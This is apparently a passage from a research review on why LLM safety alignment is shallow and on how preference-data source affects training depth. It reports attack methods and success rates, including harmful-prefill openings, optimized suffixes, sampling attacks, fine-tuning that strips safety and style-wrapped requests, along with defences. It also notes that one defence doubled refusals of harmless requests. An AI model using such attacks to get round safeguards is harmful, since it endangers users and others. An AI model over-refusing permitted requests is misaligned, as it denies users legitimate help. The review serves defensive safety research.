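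Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a related explanation for SFT and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already assigns a high probability to its next words, so training has less to correct. In SFT, the push on the score of a correct token with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$. Their theorem assumes that $p$ comes close to one after the opening, but they treat values around 0.5 as high enough for ordinary prose. At 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, so this effect can explain why training changes the predictions of later tokens less, but not why it would leave them unchanged. Preference data may add to the imbalance, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the early tokens often carry the signal that distinguishes preferred responses.

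### Training a model to recover

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing cases, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the reply began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, followed by the refusal. These combined replies are incoherent, and neither a person nor a model would be likely to write them. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the team also trained it on harmless requests paired with its original answers.

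They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Request carries a suffix optimized to cause compliance (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Attacker varies the sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |

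The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement on the last two attacks matters most, because the training examples were not modeled on those attacks.

Recovery becomes harder further into a reply. In Young's analysis of a penalty for failing to recover, training adds a fixed amount $b$ to the log-odds of a refusing word. If the base model gives such a word the probability $p_0$, the new probability is

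$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+b\right)$$

With $b=6$, a 1% chance of recovery becomes about 80%, but a 0.01% chance becomes only about 4%. A refusal is probably very unlikely under the base model after a long harmful passage, so the same training would achieve less there.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports such a decline. When replies began with 500 tokens of harmful text, a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Recovery training did not protect against one automated method of rewording harmful requests, which succeeded 92% of the time before training and 94% after. Fifty steps of ordinary SFT on Alpaca also weakened its effect, reducing the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

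### Putting a decision before the reply

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text determines how a reply goes, but they change what that text contains. The model opens with an assessment of what the user intends instead of a refusal phrase, then writes a one-word decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. The design targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

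The training used reinforcement learning on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model when its final decision matches the known label and a reply follows, but no judge evaluates the reply. The table shows this version's results in percent.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: before | After | Qwen3-8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, average of five multi-turn tests | 59.9 | 90.4 | 46.1 | 93.4 |
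| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0 | 54.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |

Without training, asking the models for an assessment and a decision raised the safety averages only to 66.3% and 71.8%. Both trained models refused more than half of XSB's requests, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. XSTest and XSB deliberately use harmless requests that look suspicious, so the models would refuse less often in everyday use. Even so, part of the safety gain probably comes from the models refusing more readily.

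Safety depends mostly on the decision itself. When the team removed the decision but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against human-written attacks the model was less safe than the untrained model. Overwriting the decision could also make the reply more or less safe. The trained model's KL divergence from the same model before training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

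The model makes its safety decision in an assessment before the reply instead of in the reply's opening words, but that decision still governs most of what follows. An attacker now has to influence the assessment rather than the opening words. The tests replayed scripted conversations, so they do not show how well the design would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

### Fine-tuning can undo safety

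Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for their own purposes, and this can remove its safety training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations also raised the rate, to 23.4%. The harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens, because the aligned model had given compliant openings very little probability, which made the loss there large.

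The team therefore designed a loss that holds the early tokens in place. It multiplies the usual SFT update for token $y_t$ by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight starts at one and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. $\beta_t$ was 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so a token that had become ten times as likely kept 2% of its weight. After the fifth token, $\beta_t$ was 0.1, and a token with the same increase kept 89%.

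This constraint reduced the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%, and after training on conversation summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%. The quality of the summaries hardly changed, although Llama's accuracy on GSM8K after maths training was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Protecting mainly five positions preserved nearly all of the model's safety, which is strong evidence that its safety had come from those positions. The method helps only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, as a company that fine-tunes models for its customers might.

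### Harmless training in a particular style

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken safety for requests in the same style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks into a style, such as "create a list of", and a harmful subject. Of 36 aligned models, 32 fulfilled more of the full requests than of the subjects alone. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a subject alone is barely a request, but the team also found the effect in a controlled test with styles they had added themselves.

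Their fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples written as lists or poems. After training, the attack success rate rose most for harmful requests that asked for the same style. Whether the style wording came at the start or the end of the request made little difference, and mixing plain requests into the training data reduced the effect.

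Xiao and colleagues then compared defences, using 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the style the model had been trained on.

| Style | No defence | Safety examples in mixed styles | Early-token constraint | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 |
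| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | +0.2 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −8.4 |

The last column shows the paper's own method, SafeStyle, which adds just 50 safety examples rewritten in the style of the training data. Ordinary safety examples protected the model much less when the training data were poems, so what it learned about refusing did not fully transfer between styles.

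Qi and colleagues' constraint also prevented almost all of the increase. This suggests that training on a style weakens safety largely by changing how the model opens its replies. The constraint was less reliable on Gemma-3-12B, where the attack success rate for Shakespearean English rose by 26.7 points with the constraint and by 16.0 points without any defence. The constraint also usually made the models worse at learning the style.

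### Why uniform refusals are easier to reverse

The variety of the safety data affects how long its effects last. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of SFT on a model's safety into a "driving force", which comes from the new training data, and a "rebound force", which comes from the model's existing probabilities. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at one position is

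$$F=-s\sum_i a_i^2+(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $s$ is the probability that the reply will end up safe, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ coming next in safe and unsafe replies. A negative value pulls the model away from safety.

Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe replies start with any of ten words equally often. If its safe replies all start with the same word, the force is −0.89. If its safe replies are spread evenly over ten other words, the force is only −0.08. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has two stock openings, would be much closer to the first case.

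To test this, Huang and colleagues gave base models safety training with four datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles, and then fine-tuned them on other data. At the same level of safety, models trained on more uniform refusals lost it faster. This happened even when the second dataset was Alpaca, which has little to do with safety and so should exert little driving force. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size and describe the results as consistent with the theory. The analysis covers only SFT, not DPO or reinforcement learning.

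Further fine-tuning did not erase all the effects of earlier training. After the models' safety had returned to roughly its starting level, the team repeated the original safety training. Models that had received more of it the first time became safe again faster. Likewise, harmful behaviour quickly returned in models that had been trained out of it. Two models can therefore behave alike in a safety test and still differ in how easily further training would change them.

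### Shallow in the reply, but not necessarily inside the model

A model can continue a harmful answer while its activations still contain a clear sign that the text is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found this sign by inserting, partway through a reply, the marker that normally starts a chat model's turn. A linear classifier applied to the activations at the marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in most of the model families they tested. The classifier was much less accurate at the last ordinary word of the reply.

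They turned this into two defences. One inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens and stops the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. The other stops the reply whenever the classifier detects harm. The table gives refusal rates in percent on four test sets for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text.

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3 |
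| Recovery training | 47–61 |
| Inserting the marker | 79–94 |
| Classifier | 99.7–100 |

The classifier stopped only 0.4% of the replies to XSTest's harmless requests. It also kept working after the fine-tuning that made recovery training ineffective, with a refusal rate above 99% after 1,000 steps on Alpaca and about 90% after training on harmful data.

The classifier results alone do not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models have an innate sense of harm that persists throughout a reply. The success of a classifier trained on thousands of labelled conversations shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it to decide what to write. The information may not come from safety training, since any model that follows what a text is about could represent that it describes a crime. A DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given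 the marker still gave the classifier a nearly perfect signal.

The experiment with the marker is better evidence, because the model wrote the refusals itself. But the marker also creates a new beginning, which is where safety training has its effect. The result fits Qi and colleagues' account, because refusal remained tied to the start of a turn even though the information needed to refuse was available much later. Earlier work is consistent with this. Chen, Perin and colleagues reproduced nearly all of tuning's effect on harmful requests by adjusting only a base model's last layer, so the earlier layers must already have carried enough information to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones.

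"Shallow" can also mean that a behaviour depends on few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites findings that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models and that 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the causal effect. It also cites evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, which would explain how a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The paper's own comparison of SFT, SFT with written reasoning and ORPO found that the training method, as well as the safety data, determines how a model computes a refusal.

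*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that short insertions at any point in a reply, not just the beginning, can change how safely a model continues. How closely a model's activations matched the directions associated with refusal did not predict how well it withstood these insertions, so an internal sign of safety does not guarantee safe behaviour.

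## Whether the source of the data affects how deep the change goes

The disputes over data sources and superficial alignment both bear on whether one copy of a model would change more deeply than another if the two learned from preference pairs by different writers. The arguments in these disputes lead to opposite predictions.

If preference tuning teaches a model surface cues, off-policy pairs should change it less deeply than on-policy pairs. The two responses in an off-policy pair may come from different writers, who often have different habits, such as how they lay out a response. A model can learn those habits instead of what makes one response better. It has fewer such differences to learn from when it wrote both responses itself.

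On the reweighting view, on-policy training should have smaller effects than off-policy training, because it only makes the model's existing responses more or less likely. Lin and Han (2026) point out in *Surgical Post-Training* that a model trained only on its own responses can't learn from correct answers it never produces, but a stronger model or a person can supply them.

Reweighting can still change a model a lot. The formula for DPO's optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then normalizes. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose reward is one point above all the others becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them, so a response that starts at one in a million ends at about 2%. In theory, DPO on off-policy pairs also reweights the starting model, but in practice those pairs can include responses the model would almost never have sampled.

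### Four meanings of "superficial"

The two predictions use "superficial" in different senses. A change can be superficial because:

- the model's output probabilities have hardly moved;
- the new behaviour depends on a cue that is irrelevant to the reason for it;
- a little further training reverses it;
- the model can do nothing that it could not do before.

The surface-cue prediction is mainly about irrelevant cues, and the reweighting prediction is about small movements and the lack of new capabilities. A change can be superficial in one sense and not in another. Two examples are Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal of harmful requests and, from *The Imitation Game*, reinforcement learning with GRPO on reasoning problems.

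| Sense of "superficial" | Llama-2's refusals | GRPO on reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in probabilities | No: the usual reply to a harmful request changes from compliance to refusal | Yes: only 0.2% of token positions shifted |
| Irrelevant cue | Yes: refusal depends heavily on the reply's first few words | Probably not: scores rose on puzzles in formats absent from training |
| Easy reversal | Yes: six updates on harmful examples undid most of it | Unknown |
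| No new capability | Yes: the base model also declines once it has the opening words of a refusal | Unknown: the starting model might solve the same puzzles with more attempts |

Even the first row depends on the unit of measurement. Llama-2's refusals are a large change if we compare whole replies, but a small one if we count the token positions where safety training has much effect.

### Token shifts after SFT and GRPO

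*The Imitation Game* counts token shifts for SFT and GRPO against the same starting model. The researchers turned programming-contest problems into everyday stories with checkable answers. For SFT, another model wrote solutions to these problems, using records of what a correct program did at each step. Half of the SFT data came from a public collection of maths solutions. In GRPO, the model learned from its own attempts. The table uses Lin and colleagues' three classes of position.

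| Class of position | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Marginal | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Shifted | 5.5% | 0.2% |

At these rates, a 1,000-token answer would have about 55 shifted positions after SFT and two after GRPO. The tokens that SFT shifted included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm", "grid", "input" and "output". GRPO's included "count", "sum", "total", "operation" and "determined". The researchers conclude that SFT taught the model to sound like its training text, while GRPO adjusted how it calculates. They base this on word clouds, which remove the context needed to tell whether "grid" was essential to a solution about a grid, or whether "total" was a stock phrase.

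GRPO improved Qwen3-8B more than SFT did, despite the smaller shift. The model's average on six tests of general reasoning rose from 60.2 to 61.7 with SFT and 63.8 with GRPO. On a set of mazes, it scored 22% before training, 22% after SFT and 40% after GRPO. A distilled DeepSeek model, however, averaged higher on the general reasoning tests after SFT (51.2) than after GRPO (50.2).

These results agree with the reweighting prediction about the size of the change, but they can't show that the source of the responses caused the difference. SFT and GRPO use different losses, GRPO had a weak KL penalty, and the SFT runs used five times GRPO's learning rate. The amount of text was probably similar, since about 1,500 SFT steps with 128 examples each and 190 GRPO steps with 1,024 responses each both come to roughly 190,000 responses. The paper does not identify which of its three starting models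 it used for the token count, but all three had probably already had some alignment tuning, so the percentages are not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' figures for base models.

### How many weights change

The size of a change can also be measured in the model's weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. They define update sparsity as the share of weights that stay the same:

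$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the ones that changed. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning, both called "RL" in the paper, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the model, and training them alone seems to be enough to produce the effects of full training. When the team repeated a DPO run and froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time, the new model matched the fully trained one in 94% of its weights and averaged slightly higher on five tests (41.9 compared with 40.3).

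Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the main cause is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Their evidence includes the closest available comparison of how DPO changes a model's weights when the training data differs in kind.

| Model | Method | Data close to the model's own distribution? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
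| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, with repeated resampling | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | 7.7% |

This pattern supports the reweighting prediction, but each row comes from a different training recipe, and the DPO rows also use different models. The paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr where its table has 7.7%, so at least one figure is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues count data as "close to the model's own distribution" if the model has already learned it through SFT, whoever wrote it, so the phrase can include off-policy data.

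### Rounding and learning rates

Later work has challenged the idea that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Models usually store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent very small changes. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), a weight $w$ stays the same in BF16 unless it moves by roughly $|w|/256$, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, typical for reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.02 takes about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. At $2\times10^{-5}$, which Sun and colleagues used for SFT, it takes about four.

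Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured a single GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model in several formats. In an average step, 99.5% of the weights changed in a 32-bit format, 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that rounding also suppresses small updates in DPO.

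The learning rates also differed in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison. For the models in that study, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists rates between $2\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, compared with $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ for two of the models trained with reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues' results also depend on their choice of threshold. They ignored any change of up to 0.00001, and with a threshold a thousand times smaller, their highest figure falls from 96.0% to 71.8%.

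Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a threshold that scales with each weight. SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers left 36% to 92% unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning. They call the sparsity a surface artifact, but they still found that SFT tended to change the weights that contribute most to the main directions of each weight matrix, while reinforcement learning mostly changed others.

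Rounding cannot be the whole explanation either, because training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged, so many of its updates must have cancelled out. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT made much larger updates than reinforcement learning at the same learning rate and with the same amount of data. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the total update was about 250 times as large for SFT as for reinforcement learning. SFT moved 93% of weights by more than 0.00001, while reinforcement learning moved about 20% by that much.

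SFT therefore seems to change a model's weights more than reinforcement learning does, at least as developers usually run them. It is much less certain that on-policy data is the reason. In one test, Miahi and Belilovsky generated new responses only once every 32 steps, and over 98.5% of BF16 values still did not change at each step. This rules out the explanation that responses must come from the model's current version. But they did come from a recent version of the same model, so training on the model's own responses could still be the reason. The optimizer matters too, since *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent changed far fewer weights than a version of Adam did in the same kind of training.

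The number of changed weights is also weak evidence about the other senses of "superficial", since a small set of weights could hold either a new skill or a habit of using bullet points. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, removing part of the SFT update barely affected performance, while removing part of the reinforcement learning update caused a clear drop. Much of SFT's larger change may therefore have been unnecessary for the task.

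### Comparisons that keep DPO fixed

No published study seems to count token shifts in DPO models that differ only in the source of their preference pairs. The closest studies measure how good the answers are. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used DPO to train a lightly tuned Mistral model on either pairs of its own responses or pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The same reward model chose the best and worst responses in both cases. Training on Qwen's responses gave better results on AlpacaEval. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been tuned more, the models' own responses worked better. Sun and colleagues also measured win rates. Either better layout or better arguments can raise a win rate, so neither study tests how deep the change goes.

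Results from SFT and reinforcement learning cannot fill this gap, because the loss affects how much a model changes. Lin and Han had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct Qwen3-8B's wrong maths answers with as few edits as possible, which gave them 4,000 pairs of nearly identical texts. SFT on the corrected answers steadily reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, but DPO on the same pairs did not.

To find out whether the rejected answers made the difference, they trained another model on the corrected answers alone, using the loss

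$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y)\big)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. This model kept its abilities about as well as the DPO model. As in DPO, the weight on each example shrinks as the model learns it, here in proportion to $1-\sigma(\beta\Delta(y))$. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once the log-ratio reaches 30. SFT has no reference model and keeps pushing. A difference in depth between an SFT model and a DPO model may therefore reflect this built-in brake, even if both learned from the same text.

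### Testing a model on its own responses

The source of the responses matters in testing as well as in training. Many tests show a model fixed responses and measure how it scores or ranks them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that such tests can't establish how the model behaves when it writes its own. General principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often leave several options open. Given a vague request, a model may ask for clarification, answer, refuse or offer something more limited, and its choice appears only in the text it generates.

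Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $q$ the distribution of responses in a fixed dataset, and $\ell(x,y)$ a measure of how bad a response is, from 0 to $L_{\max}$. Razeghi compares two averages:

$$R_{\text{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

and proves that

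$$\lvert R_{\text{own}}-R_{\text{fixed}}\rvert\le 2L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when each response has the same probability under the model as in the dataset, and 1 when the two have no responses in common.

Suppose a model answers 40% of vague requests, asks for clarification on 40% and refuses 20%. The dataset contains equal numbers of answers and refusals, and no clarifying questions. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.4. If clarifying questions are the bad responses and score 1, while the others score 0, the model's true average is 0.4 and the dataset's is 0. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.8, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary for scores between 0 and $L_{\max}$, so the gap here can be at most 0.4.

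The result only limits how large the gap can be and does not show that it is large in practice. For long responses, two models' distributions may hardly overlap, and then the limit rules out almost nothing. $R_{\text{fixed}}$ as Razeghi defines it doesn't depend on the model, since the responses and their scores are fixed. Real tests usually measure which of two responses the model ranks higher, which does depend on the model. But the argument still applies to them, because Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at ranking responses was a poor predictor of how well it wrote.

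Tests of how deep the change goes often use text that one of the models did not write, such as the tuned model's answers in token-shift analysis or the harmful openings in safety tests. This could bias a comparison of data sources. For example, if GPT-4o wrote the test responses, a model tuned on GPT-4o's pairs would have trained on similar text, while a model tuned on its own responses would not. A fair test needs to measure each model on its own replies, with fixed text as an additional measurement.

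### An experiment that could decide between the predictions

A direct test would start with one SFT model and train three copies with DPO on the same prompts. One copy would train on pairs written by the model itself, one on pairs from a stronger model, and one on pairs from human writers working without AI help. Both responses in each pair would come from the same source, so that authorship could not indicate which response was preferred. Several people would share the human writing so that one person's habits could not indicate it either.

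The three sets of pairs would need to match in response length and in the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that DPO sometimes works better on two randomly picked off-policy responses than on the best and worst of six, so the way developers select pairs can change the result. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs made models wordier when the reward model that selected them gave long answers higher scores, so a model can learn a surface cue from its own responses too.

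Researchers could match the sets by collecting four responses to each prompt from each source. From the six possible pairs for each source, they would pick the one closest to a common target for quality gap and length. With 5,000 prompts, people would have to write 20,000 responses for the human set, making it by far the most expensive.

A stronger model's responses would usually be better on both sides of the pair, so matching the gap between them does not match their overall quality. A fourth set, from a different model about as capable as the starting one, would help separate the effect of authorship from the effect of quality.

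One labeller, unrelated to any of the writers, would score all the responses without knowing their source, and people would check a sample of the scores. The DPO settings would stay the same throughout, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should also compare the models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as Tang and colleagues did. A control run with random labels would show how much a model changes just from training on a given kind of text.

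The table lists four outcomes to measure and the results that would favour each prediction.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Favours the surface-cue prediction | Favours the reweighting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token shift | Compare each copy with the starting model along both models' answers, and have people classify the shifted tokens in context | Off-policy pairs mostly shift tokens of style | Own pairs shift fewer tokens, nearly all to choices the starting model already ranked highly |
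| Transfer | Use new subjects and formats, including problems the starting model fails in hundreds of attempts | Gains from off-policy pairs fade when the format changes | Only off-policy pairs help with problems the starting model never solved |
| Resistance to pressure | Use repeated objections and adaptive jailbreaks, and count refusals of harmless requests | Models trained on off-policy pairs give in more often | The model trained on its own pairs stays closer to the starting model's rate of giving in |
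| Reversal | Fine-tune every copy on the same new data and count the updates until half the gain is gone | Gains from off-policy pairs disappear sooner | Gains from own pairs disappear sooner |

The tests of pressure would need many more than the 100 harmful requests in Wang and colleagues' comparison. If two models fulfil about half of the requests, detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 1,600 requests per model. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect of the data.

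Both predictions could be partly right. Off-policy pairs might shift more tokens, mostly stylistic ones, while a model's own on-policy pairs shift fewer tokens but produce gains that hold up better under pressure. Alternatively, a stronger model's pairs might teach solutions the starting model never found, and the new skill might last through further tuning. That result would be strong evidence against the surface-cue prediction, even if the model also picked up the stronger model's formatting habits.
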